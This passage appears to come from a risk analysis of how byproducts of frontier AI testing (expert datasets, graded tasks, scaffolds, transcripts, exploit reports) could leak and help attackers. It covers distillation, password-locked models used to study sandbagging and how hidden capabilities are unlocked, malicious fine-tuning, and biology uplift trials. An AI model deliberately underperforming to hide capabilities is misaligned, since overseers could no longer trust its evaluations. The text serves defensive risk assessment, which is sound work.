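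Demonstrations and specialist-written graded tasks come closest to meeting all the argument's premises. The argument is weakest for synthetic examples and scaffolds, because a competent attacker could usually make or download something similar.

### Weights hold the skill

The usual argument for prioritising weights is that they hold a model's general skill, while byproducts only direct it. RAND calls weights the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation because a thief who has them can abuse the model almost without restraint. VentureBeat quotes RAND as saying that weights "uniquely represent the result of many different costly and challenging prerequisites", such as computing power, data and better algorithms. A thief who retrains the stolen model can also replace many of the byproducts by having it produce new examples, transcripts and outputs, which a dataset can't do on its own.

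Vergara-Browne and colleagues provide the best evidence for this view. They studied the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that a language model learns most of what it knows in pre-training, the long first stage on huge amounts of text, and that later training merely brings this knowledge out. To make the idea precise, they defined the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score:

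C(*T*_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task *T* when it can use the weights θ

If this number is small, the weights already hold most of what the task requires. Nobody can compute the number exactly, so the researchers built the shortest programs they could and treated the programs' lengths as upper limits on it.

The programs were tiny. Before any adaptation, the three models in the study solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of grade-school maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. The smaller Olmo3-7B reached 67.6% at best. When the researchers applied the same methods to a copy of Olmo3-7B with random weights, which had learned nothing, the best score was 1.1%. The training material was therefore nearly useless without a model that had already learned a great deal.

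Wallace and colleagues similarly expected malicious fine-tuning to improve gpt-oss in targeted areas without dramatically changing its general abilities, because the model had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning.

The maths result may not carry over to hazardous subjects. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested maths, translation and following instructions, all of which are common in the text that models learn from. A model may lack unpublished laboratory know-how altogether, in which case a few hundred bytes cannot bring it out.

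A short file can also be hard to produce. The researchers measured only the finished program, not the data and computing they used to find it. A safe's combination is only a few digits long, but it is worth stealing because finding it by trial and error takes so long. A short, expert-written dataset could be worth stealing for the same reason, even if the model supplies most of the skill.

The main reply to the objection is that attackers can now download much of the general skill. On most of OpenAI's biology tests, at least one existing open model scored close to the maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b without retraining. Stealing the fine-tuned weights would therefore have gained a thief little, whereas the unpublished expert questions were not available to download. But the specialised training data seems to have improved gpt-oss-120b only modestly, so a thief might have gained little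 from that either.

The reply also fails when the tested model is far ahead of every open one. A thief who took its weights would get skill that a dataset may not be able to give a weaker model. Even with OpenAI's specially made set of faulty protocols, for instance, gpt-oss-120b fell short of the experts. Whether stealing the weights or the dataset would be worse therefore depends largely on how far the tested model is ahead of the open models available at the time.

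Better open models would make a stolen dataset easier to use, but they might also make it less necessary. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compared Olmo3-7B before and after post-training, the stage that turns a model into a useful assistant. The model needed a program of about 625 kilobytes to reach its best maths score before post-training, but anything beyond about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference afterwards, perhaps partly because the post-training had included data for the same task. An attacker with a well-prepared open model might likewise need only a small part of a stolen dataset, or none of it if the model has already learned the skill.

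## Does training data made for one model work on another?

Treating byproducts as a separate hazard makes sense only if they work with models other than the one under test. Most of the public evidence on whether training data does so comes from harmless subjects, especially competition maths, where a program can check the answers.

### How skills pass between models as text

In the original form of distillation, the student model learns to match the probabilities that the teacher model gives to every possible next token. This rarely works between different families of models, because they split text into different tokens and companies often keep these probabilities private. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) describes the usual alternative. The teacher writes out its reasoning and an answer to each question, and the researchers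 discard examples with wrong answers and train the student on the rest by supervised fine-tuning. The resulting dataset is text, so any language model can train on it.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained six smaller open models on 800,000 examples produced using R1, its model that reasons at length before answering (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The six models came from two other companies' families, Qwen and Llama, and had between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights).

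On AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American high school maths competition, R1 scored 79.8%. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 72.6%, and the largest Llama student, which is twice the size, scored 70.0%. The smallest student scored 28.9%, three times as much as OpenAI's GPT-4o. But on the science questions in GPQA, it scored 33.8%, while GPT-4o scored 49.9%. The smallest model seems to have learned from the examples how to work through a maths problem without gaining a matching command of science.

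### Measuring how much of the gap closes

One way to compare such results is to calculate the share of the gap between the two models that training recovers:

share recovered = (tuned − weak) / (strong − weak)

Here "weak" is the student's score before training, "tuned" its score afterwards, and "strong" the teacher's score. Suppose an open model repairs 20% of the faults in the museum's Linotype simulator, and a stronger closed model repairs 80%. After training on the stronger model's answers, the open model repairs 56%. The share recovered is (56 − 20) / (80 − 20) = 36/60, or 60%.

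The share of the gap recovered can change even when the tuned model does not. If a new closed model repairs 92% of the faults, the same student has recovered only 36 of the 72 percentage points, or 50%. The share also does not show whether the student is good enough for a given use. If a volunteer needs a model that gets at least 70% of repairs right, closing 60% of the original gap is not enough.

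Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) provide real scores for the formula in *s1*. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in maths, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write out its reasoning and an answer to each. They narrowed these to 1,000 by removing questions that two Qwen models could already answer, spreading their choices across 50 fields and favouring examples with long reasoning. Training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

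Before training, the Qwen model solved 8 of the 30 AIME problems. Afterwards it solved 15, while Gemini solved 18. Training recovered (15 − 8) / (18 − 8), or 70%, of the original gap between the two models. One more or one fewer correct answer from the trained Qwen model would have changed this figure by ten percentage points, so it is approximate.

The choice of examples seems to have mattered more than their number. A model trained on the selected set solved 15 problems, while one trained on 1,000 examples picked at random solved 11. A model trained on all 59,000 examples solved 16, but training it took 394 hours of chip time, compared with 7 for the selected set. Someone who stole the selected file would benefit from the sorting without needing the larger collection.

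Newer work also suggests that data quality matters more than quantity. *Collaborative Reasoning Distillation via Cross-Feedback and Coherent Curation* (2026) claims that 10,000 carefully selected examples improved a 1.5-billion-parameter student as much as 600,000 ordinary ones. The student's score still rose with more selected data, from 28.1% with 10,000 examples to 35.1% with 50,000. In *AgentArk* (2026), by contrast, a 0.6-billion-parameter student often stopped improving or got worse as the researchers added data.

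The evidence from hazardous domains is mixed. OpenAI's biology data seems to have helped gpt-oss only modestly, but researchers reported in January 2026 that training weaker open models on a stronger model's answers closed part of the gap between them in a hazardous domain.

### Bringing out a skill is easier than teaching one

Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that their model had learned to reason in pre-training and that the 1,000 examples only activated the ability, in line with the superficial alignment hypothesis. If they are right, their result is only weak evidence that a similar dataset could give a model a skill it lacks.

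The password experiments described earlier were designed around this distinction. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* says a model exhibits a capability if it gives good responses across a representative set of inputs, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would get it to do so. A prompt that asks a model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a whole French dictionary is not, because it supplies the missing knowledge.

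The main experiments used models of about 7 billion parameters, which imitated much weaker models while locked. On tasks with long answers, such as coding or maths problems, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. The researchers suggest that a full written answer gives the model more information and is harder to memorise than a single letter.

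The demonstrations for the code and maths tasks came from GPT-4, which had not been involved in hiding the maths skill. The demonstrations therefore did not have to come from the model being unlocked.

Several attempts failed or fell short:

- Models that had to explain mistakes in computer code never regained their full performance, probably because they could not imitate the reference explanations well.
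- Demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, often left the student far below its hidden level, however many the researchers used.
- Training on a subject where the researchers had not hidden anything did little to recover skills in the subjects where they had.
- Reinforcement learning made poor progress in maths when the locked model started out imitating a very weak one, because it seldom found a correct answer to learn from.

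The experiments may make hidden skills look easier to recover than they usually are, because the researchers had trained the models to do the tasks well before hiding the skill. In a separate experiment, tiny models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked later.

Later work has tested other ways to recover hidden skills. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) covers eleven password-locked models and reports that reference-grafting worked as well as fine-tuning. It reached its limit on models with a sturdier lock, which changes their internal representations as well as their answers. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) also uses the sturdier lock, on the assumption that it is harder to break. Nobody knows which lock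 better resembles how a skill might be hidden in an ordinary model.

If a thief's model already has a skill, almost any decent set of examples may bring it out, so a stolen file adds little that the thief could not get elsewhere. The file is most useful when the model lacks the skill, but that is also when a small file is least likely to be enough to teach it.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to keep dangerous subjects out of pre-training. In several studies, the resulting models had much less knowledge of biological risks and were more resistant to learning harmful behaviour from a few examples. But the results are mixed, and filtering had little effect on gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues also expect that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a gap in a model's knowledge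 makes a large dataset more valuable to an attacker.

How a model's scores rise with more training data gives a rough clue to whether it is learning something new. In *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026), a student model's score on a set of chemistry tasks rose from 19.3 to 32.5 as the training set grew from 50,000 to 360,000 examples, with no sign of levelling off. This looks more like teaching the model something new than unlocking a skill it already had, as the single demonstration did with the hidden coding skill. A few specialists could not write nearly that many examples by hand.

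### The same file helps some models much more than others

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained four Qwen models of different sizes on the same 20,480 maths examples, all written by a larger Qwen model. The 14-billion-parameter model improved across a wide range of tests. The 8-billion and 4-billion models improved less. The 1.7-billion model learned to write at length like the larger model without learning to reason like it, and its results improved little or got worse, even in maths.

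Ren and colleagues also trained three models, each on a different version of the data. The first version kept only the tidy final solutions, without the long reasoning. The second used the same questions with solutions written by people, which were often short and sometimes skipped steps. The third replaced the maths questions with Countdown, a game where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The table shows the percentage of AIME 2024 problems that each model solved.

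| Training data | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | InternLM2.5-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 12.0 | 1.7 |
| Maths with full reasoning | 66.0 | 47.7 | 16.7 |
| Same maths, final solutions only | 17.0 | 13.3 | 5.0 |
| Same questions, solutions by people | 14.0 | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Countdown with full reasoning | 41.7 | 26.0 | 2.3 |

InternLM2.5-20B is the largest of the three models, but it started out the weakest and gained the least from the full reasoning. A model's size is therefore a poor predictor of how much it can learn from a file.

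Expert demonstrations could still be useful, even though the solutions written by people gave poor results. Those solutions varied in quality and left out the trial and error that seems to have helped the models most. The mechanics' Linotype diagnoses would include the wrong guesses worth ruling out, so they would be closer to the full reasoning. A file containing only laboratory instructions would probably be less useful for training than one that also records how an expert recovers from mistakes.

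A strong teacher model doesn't guarantee good training data either. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, had 11 models write solutions to the same 5,000 maths problems and trained five student models on each set. One 14-billion-parameter student's average score on four maths tests ranged from 54.1% to 77.4%, depending on the teacher. The strongest teachers often did not produce the best students. Solutions by OpenAI's two gpt-oss models gave fairly poor results, perhaps because their way of reasoning was unfamiliar to the students.

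To explain this, Yang and colleagues looked at how each student would have continued the teacher's text. A token's surprisal is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the student gives it, and its rank is its place in the student's list of likely next tokens. They divided the total rank by the total surprisal:

rank-surprisal ratio = Σ rank / Σ surprisal

A low ratio means that the student was unlikely to write the text itself, but that the tokens were still near the top of its ranking of possible next tokens. Such text is new to the student but familiar enough to learn from. The ratio had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with the students' results. The ratio depends on the student, so the same file can have a good ratio for one model and a bad one for another. A dataset made for a closed model may therefore lose some of its value on an open model, even though the open model can train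 on it without conversion.

### Other limits on reusing the data

Training on one subject sometimes helps with another. In experiments by Ren and colleagues, the maths examples raised Qwen3-14B's score on coding problems from 37.5% to 55.1%, and its score on GPQA from 44.1% to 63.3%. Training on code examples instead brought the coding score to 66.9%. The broad gains appeared only after several passes through the data. A single pass brought little benefit outside maths, and some scores fell.

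The chemistry training had a much narrower effect. As the student model improved on the tasks it was trained on, its results barely changed on related tests and got slightly worse in other fields. One explanation is that habits such as checking an answer help in many subjects, while facts about chemistry do not. Hazardous know-how is probably more like those facts, so a dataset about one step of a dangerous process might not help a model much with the other steps, although nobody has shown this with the public experiments on maths and chemistry.

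Students can also inherit their teachers' weaknesses. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) compares two teachers of the same size, each used to train a small model to summarise articles. The student scored 75.1 with the teacher that reasoned before answering and 56.9 with the other, which was no better than with no training.

A student model can sometimes outperform the teacher model that produced its training data. In the password experiments, students trained on Llama 7B's answers did better than Llama 7B itself, probably because they had already learned more than their teacher and did not copy all its mistakes. The examples in the *s1* set did not all have to be right either. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the answers correct, and Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones because they wanted to teach the process of reasoning. That is reasonable when the model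 has already learned the maths, but a model learning an unfamiliar laboratory technique has less background knowledge to protect it from a confident error, and checking each example may take an experiment instead of a few seconds of computing.

Answers written by models can also go out of date quickly. Muennighoff and colleagues soon made a second version of their dataset, replacing Gemini's reasoning with DeepSeek-R1's, and the model trained on it was better. Yang and colleagues later found that, for four of the five student models in their study, solutions by a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model worked as well as or better than those by R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

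The new version of the *s1* dataset kept the same 1,000 questions but replaced the answers. Ren and colleagues got similar results when they kept their maths questions and had R1 write the answers. This suggests that well-chosen questions in a hazardous dataset may stay useful longer than a model's answers. Expert demonstrations that contain unpublished knowledge should also stay useful longer than synthetic examples, because a newer model can't write a better version of something it has never learned.

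### Do graded tasks travel better?

Graded tasks avoid one of the obstacles to learning from written solutions, because the student has no teacher's style to adapt to. DeepSeek's researchers trained R1-Zero, a version of R1, from a base model using graded tasks and no demonstrations. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Weaker models often do better with demonstrations than with reinforcement learning. When DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, their answers on AIME grew longer and more repetitive but not meaningfully more accurate. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 47.0% after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, but a student of the same size trained on R1's examples reached 72.6%.

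A model's specialisation mattered as well as its size. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in maths reached 22.3% through reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-trained version. The maths model was presumably good enough at maths to find some correct answers at the start, which the poorly performing models in the password experiments could not do.

Ren and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, using the same maths questions and Qwen3-14B. Supervised fine-tuning did better on all five reasoning tests. They warn against generalising from this result, because the two methods used different amounts of compute and reinforcement learning is sensitive to how the grader awards points.

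This evidence suggests that demonstrations transfer better to weaker models and graded tasks to stronger ones, but it covers only a few models. Yang and colleagues trained a wide range of models on one set of written solutions. None of these groups did the same with graded tasks, so it is unknown how much a task's value varies from model to model.

The grader also has to work away from where its makers built it. Any computer can grade a hacking challenge, but someone has to carry out a laboratory procedure to see whether it works, so portable biology tasks will mostly test what a model knows.

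Demonstrations and graded tasks can also make up for each other's weaknesses. DeepSeek trained its six students only on examples, but expected that adding reinforcement learning could improve them substantially. In the password experiments, training first on mediocre demonstrations often let reinforcement learning reach a high score in fewer steps. A leaked collection containing both would therefore be useful with more models than either kind alone.

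## What could someone do with the scaffolds, transcripts and outputs alone?

Scaffolds, transcripts and finished outputs can help even people who can't train a model, while datasets and graded tasks are mainly useful to those who can. A scaffold works with an existing model without further training, a person or another AI system can learn from a transcript, and a finished output can be used without a model.

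### How much the software around a model matters

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 Astra scored 62.7% with the organisation's Standard scaffold (usually called a harness in the AI industry) and 99.9% with another scaffold, the Provider Adapter. The weights were the same in both tests.

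Each figure is Astra's best across six settings for how much the model reasons. The Provider Adapter raised the score from 62.7% to 98.6% at the highest setting and from 17.5% to 98.0% at the low setting, where it also cut the cost of the test from about $38,000 to about $21,000.

The two scaffolds differ in what the model retains. Under the Standard scaffold, Astra keeps the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses conversations that grow too long.

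OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar gain for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output. The official software had discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. It had also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI has an interest in blaming a low score on the test, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra also suggest that the test software can lower scores.

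Such large differences make it easy to compare models unfairly. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the news site's own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard scaffold. Astra's comparable score was 62.7%.

A thief would gain nothing from this scaffold, because the two settings behind the improvement are ordinary options in OpenAI's public service. Better software also doesn't help every model this much. Extra scaffolding produced only minor gains in the gpt-oss hacking tests.

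### Using a scaffold with another model

Several research groups have developed a scaffold with one model and then used it unchanged with others. In *HarnessCompass* (2026), a scaffold developed with GPT-5.4 raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate from 70.0% to 73.8%. In *Harness^2* (2026), the gains from a scaffold refined for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash varied widely between models. On coding tasks, it raised the score of GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model, from 58.5 to 75.8. It added 2.6 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and only 0.3 for Gemini 3.7 Flash, even though that model is from the same family as Gemini 3.5 Flash.

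A good scaffold can also make up for a model's smaller size. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), AI models wrote scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, and the best one raised its scores above those of the full-size GPT-5.4 on all four benchmarks. But the larger model had no scaffold, so the comparison favours the smaller one. The smaller model's score on one benchmark was also nearly perfect because the scaffold used a reasoning shortcut that the questions allowed.

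A leaked scaffold would therefore probably work with many models, including open-weight ones that an attacker can run in private. But scaffolds are easy to make. All 11 model configurations that wrote scaffolds for *AI4AI* improved GPT-5.4-mini's average score. When ARC Prize let Astra run code in a third scaffold, the model wrote its own planners, search programs and small software libraries for each game. *Harness-Zero* (2026) cites evidence that the best scaffold varies with the subject and the model, so an attacker might do better with a new scaffold than with a leaked one.

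A scaffold is more valuable to a thief if it contains scarce knowledge. If the museum's engineers programmed the mechanics' unwritten order of checks into their Linotype software, a thief would get that know-how in a form that any suitable model could follow.

### What a successful run records

Suppose the museum's model repairs a simulated Linotype that has been leaking metal, and its final answer is that the mould wasn't closing fully. The transcript shows that the model first checked for overheated metal and found the temperature normal, then cleaned the mouthpiece, which didn't stop the leak, and only then checked the mould. A volunteer whose machine has the same fault needs only the answer, but one whose machine has a different fault would learn more from the transcript, because it shows which causes to rule out, in what order and by what signs.

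OpenAI's experiment with Sol gives a rough idea of how much the reasoning in such a record matters. Under the official software, Sol could see its recent moves and brief notes about them, but not the reasoning that led to those moves. Its score was about three times as high when OpenAI restored that reasoning. OpenAI also changed how the software handled long histories, so the reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

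ARC Prize's Provider Adapter preserves Astra's private reasoning, but ARC Prize cannot read it. An outside evaluator's transcripts of a closed model may therefore lack the reasoning, which is their most instructive part, while the developer's own copies may include it.

Four papers tested whether records of one model's runs can help a second model on harmless tasks without retraining the second model. *AutoSaddler* (2026) and *MemoHarness* (2026) describe systems that use past runs to improve a scaffold. *HarnessBridge* (2026) trained a separate controller on one model's transcripts to manage the exchange between other models and their tools. *ExpHarness* (2026) describes a system that stores lessons from past runs and retrieves the relevant ones for each new task. The table gives success rates from the first three papers.

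| Paper | Model whose runs supplied the lessons | Model that used them | Without the lessons | With them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AutoSaddler* | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% | 35.6% |
| *MemoHarness* | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.0% | 58.3% |
| *MemoHarness* | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.1% | 69.4% |
| *HarnessBridge* | One other model | GPT-5.4 Nano | 15.7% | 22.5% |
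| *HarnessBridge* | One other model | GPT-5.4 | 53.9% | 53.9% |
| *HarnessBridge* | One other model | Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.0% | 65.2% |

Most of the gains are modest, and some were measured on few tasks. Six models improved by an average of 9.8 percentage points in *MemoHarness*, and GLM-5 again gained the most, at 23.3 points. If those tests used the paper's set of 18 held-out tasks, as seems likely, the models solved fewer than two extra tasks on average. Scaffolds can cut token use by more than they raise success rates. With the *HarnessBridge* controller, GPT-5.4 succeeded just as often while using about 89% fewer tokens, which would matter to an attacker on a small budget.

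Someone who has the transcripts still has to extract the right lessons from them. Scaffolds from two rival automatic methods barely helped Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 30.2% and 31.4% with them, up from 30.0%. In *ExpHarness*, lessons from weaker models helped stronger ones and vice versa, but not as much as lessons from the receiving model's own runs. An attacker who can let a model practise on a task may therefore not need anyone else's transcripts. Transcripts would be more useful for tasks where practice is slow, expensive or likely to attract attention.

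### Exploits expire when users install the fix

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that a few weeks of testing turned up thousands of apparently serious flaws. More than 99% of what the model had found was still unfixed. Anthropic therefore had many reports on unfixed flaws, along with some working exploits, and a thief could have used these without access to Mythos.

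Anthropic withheld the details but published a cryptographic hash for some of the findings. A hash is a short string computed from a document. Nobody can reconstruct the document from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed. Carlini and colleagues promised to replace each hash with the document once disclosure was complete, no later than 135 days after Anthropic reported the flaw.

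Fixing the flaws has been slow. Anthropic's dashboard shows that by 2 November 2026 the company had reported 5,087 flaws found by its models in 680 open-source projects. To its knowledge, maintainers had fixed 629 of them, or about 12%. The models had found almost 38,000 candidates, but people have to check them, and outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376, confirming 94.2% of those as real. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports straight to maintainers without this independent check, so some of the flaws still listed as open may not exist.

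Anthropic says in *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* that it generally waits 30 days after a fix becomes available before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install the fix. An exploit can keep working for much longer on computers that nobody updates.

Anthropic's current deadline for disclosing a flaw is 90 days after reporting it. For flaws it reports from January 2027, the company aims to publish details after 30 days if they are serious and 45 days if they are not, or sooner if a fix comes out. It allows extensions, but some details could still become public before a flaw is fixed. A stolen copy of the same information would then add little.

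Better models also make stolen exploits easier to replace. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos could write exploits for publicly known flaws that many users had not yet patched. An attacker with a similar model would have less reason to steal such an exploit. A report on a flaw that nobody else knows about would still save the attacker the work of finding it.

### Biological texts last, but readers need laboratory skills

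Software updates cannot make an accurate biological document obsolete, but a reader needs equipment, materials and hands-on skill to act on it. The best evidence on how far AI can help a beginner in the laboratory comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026).

The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory between June and August 2025. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers (automatic filters for dangerous requests). They set five tasks as safe stand-ins for stages of making a virus. Some tasks were open only to people who had completed an earlier one, so not everyone attempted all five. Participants received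 goals but no instructions, and had to identify the right materials for themselves.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With only nine successes, one more or one fewer would noticeably change the comparison.

Hong and colleagues therefore also combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range is compatible with AI slightly reducing the chance of success, making no difference to it or more than doubling it. People with AI also got further on average, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

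The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that AI didn't help. The researchers planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. At the success rate they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

### From chatbots to leaked documents

The trial is only indirect evidence about leftover documents, because its participants got their written help from a chatbot. A document can't answer a follow-up question or look at a photograph of a failed experiment. But a beginner with a chatbot has to know what to ask and can't easily recognise a wrong answer. In the trial, the models frequently recommended the wrong materials for one of the core tasks.

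In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reexamined the participants' transcripts in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They found that the models had often given incorrect advice, so a lack of practical skill was not the only obstacle. This is one reason to think a document written by specialists, or an answer that testers had already graded as correct, could help a beginner more than the chatbots did. It might still not be enough. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that people learn some techniques better by watching than by reading.

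Novices gained much more from AI when the work was on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

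The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so many participants were not getting the models' best answers. A file of those answers might therefore be more useful to a novice than the model itself, for the questions it covers. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this, and someone would first have to pick out the best answers, which grading already does during elicitation.

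Both studies relied heavily on models from the same mid-2025 generation, so the models probably don't explain the difference between the studies. One of these models, OpenAI's o3, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a METR post (2026) by one of the laboratory trial's researchers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that discusses both studies, suggests AI may help substantially more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

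The age of the models limits what the trial can show about present risks. Participants got access to GPT-5 only on 7 August 2025, about two weeks before the trial ended. In an example from Rodriguez and colleagues, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong materials and method, while a 2026 model got both right. Correct advice removes one cause of failure, but it doesn't show that more beginners would finish the work. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, or as a guide to what people could do with models that have better scaffolds and tools.

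Some biologists also doubt that inexperience offers much protection. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports them. More than half of the people without AI grew cells successfully, which the researchers had expected to be difficult without a teacher. But the other two core tasks proved harder than expected, and very few people completed all three.

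### What to compare a leaked file with

To put a number on marginal risk, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, measure the help that AI gives a potential attacker with a ratio:

*U* = performance with AI / performance with existing tools

A ratio of 1 means that AI adds nothing, and a ratio of 2 means that it doubles performance. The ratio becomes infinite when AI lets people do something they could not do at all before, and Vaccaro and colleagues say this result calls for the closest scrutiny. They also recommend testing the AI alone, to see whether the person contributes anything or only passes on its answer.

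The same ratio can measure how much a leaked file helps, but the existing tools now include public AI models. Suppose volunteers repair 20% of Linotype faults with the internet, 40% when they also have a public chatbot, and 50% when they have the museum's transcripts as well. Compared with the internet alone, the ratio is 50/20, or 2.5. Most of that improvement comes from the chatbot. Compared with the internet and chatbot together, the ratio for adding the transcripts is 50/40, or 1.25. If a better chatbot later brings volunteers to 50% without the transcripts, and adding the transcripts doesn't raise that figure, the transcripts' ratio falls to 1.

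How large *U* must be to warrant concern is a matter of judgement. Vaccaro and colleagues use a fivefold improvement as their example of the smallest effect that a study should be able to detect. The upper limit of 2.62 in the laboratory trial is well below that. But if a great many people had the same help, even doubling a small chance of success could add up to a serious risk. A public chatbot reaches far more people than a stolen file is likely to, so the same value of *U* would usually be more worrying for the chatbot, unless someone posts the file online.

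## How do byproducts outlast a test and reach other teams and vendors?

The chance that a leftover file reaches someone who would misuse it depends largely on how many copies exist and who holds them. Copies multiply even when everyone is careful, because a test involves several teams and companies. Most of them need the material to do their part, and few have any reason to delete it when they finish.

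### Twelve copies of one file

This example is invented because no developer appears to have published the full history of a hazardous dataset, but each step is an ordinary part of the work. Suppose a developer commissions 1,000 expert demonstrations of the step in a dangerous biological process where novices usually get stuck. Like the set in the earlier size calculation, they take up about 20 MB. The table lists the copies in roughly the order they are made.

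| Who holds the copy | Why it exists | Why it stays |
|---|---|---|
| The specialists | They write the answers on their own computers | They may have to prove what they wrote in a dispute over pay |
| The data vendor | Its reviewers check the answers before paying for them | The client may ask for corrections |
| The data vendor's backup | Software copies every project each night | Nobody sets separate rules for one project |
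| The developer's evaluation team | Engineers prepare the file for training | The team may have to repeat the experiment |
| The developer's cloud storage | The training program reads the file from there | Storing 20 MB costs almost nothing |
| The cloud backup | It protects against accidental deletion | Deleting the original doesn't remove it |
| An engineer's laptop | The engineer is looking for a formatting error | The engineer forgets about it |
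| A company that hosts another model | The testers send it demonstrations so that its model can write synthetic examples | The company logs its customers' requests |
| The safeguards team | Its filter learns from examples which answers to block | The team retrains the filter for every new model |
| The outside evaluator | Its staff check the developer's result | They may have to defend their report |
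| The outside evaluator's cloud account | The staff run the tests on rented computers | The account outlives the project |
| The team testing the next model | It compares the new model with the old one | The comparison works only if the questions stay the same |

Backup software and the hosting company's logging system automatically save copies of a test's byproducts. The people who run the test may not know that these copies exist.

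Some copies also no longer look like the original. The safeguards team has mixed the demonstrations with harmless text and labelled each passage, the hosting company holds them as fragments in thousands of requests, and the team testing the next model has turned them into questions. Searching for the original file by name would miss all of these.

To limit copies, a developer could have the specialists work on its own computers. It could keep one working copy and one backup of their demonstrations and delete both after a year. It would then have to pay for new demonstrations if anyone questioned the result or wanted to test a later model the same way.

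### The chance of a leak

Suppose every copy has the same probability *p* of leaking in any one year, and that what happens to one copy has no bearing on the others. The earlier formula for repeated attempts then applies, with *n* copies kept for *t* years counting as *n* × *t* attempts:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nt*)

If each copy has a 1% chance of leaking per year, the chance that at least one leaks is about 45% for twelve copies kept for five years (1 − 0.99^60) and about 2% for two copies kept for one year (1 − 0.99^2). The 1% is made up, because nobody publishes a leak rate for such files. The 45% is somewhat too high because it assumes that all twelve copies exist from the start.

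The exponent is the number of copy-years, so deleting copies late still lowers the risk. If the developer and its partners kept all twelve copies for the first year and two for the next four years, the total would be 12 + 8 = 20 copy-years, and the chance of a leak would fall from 45% to about 18%.

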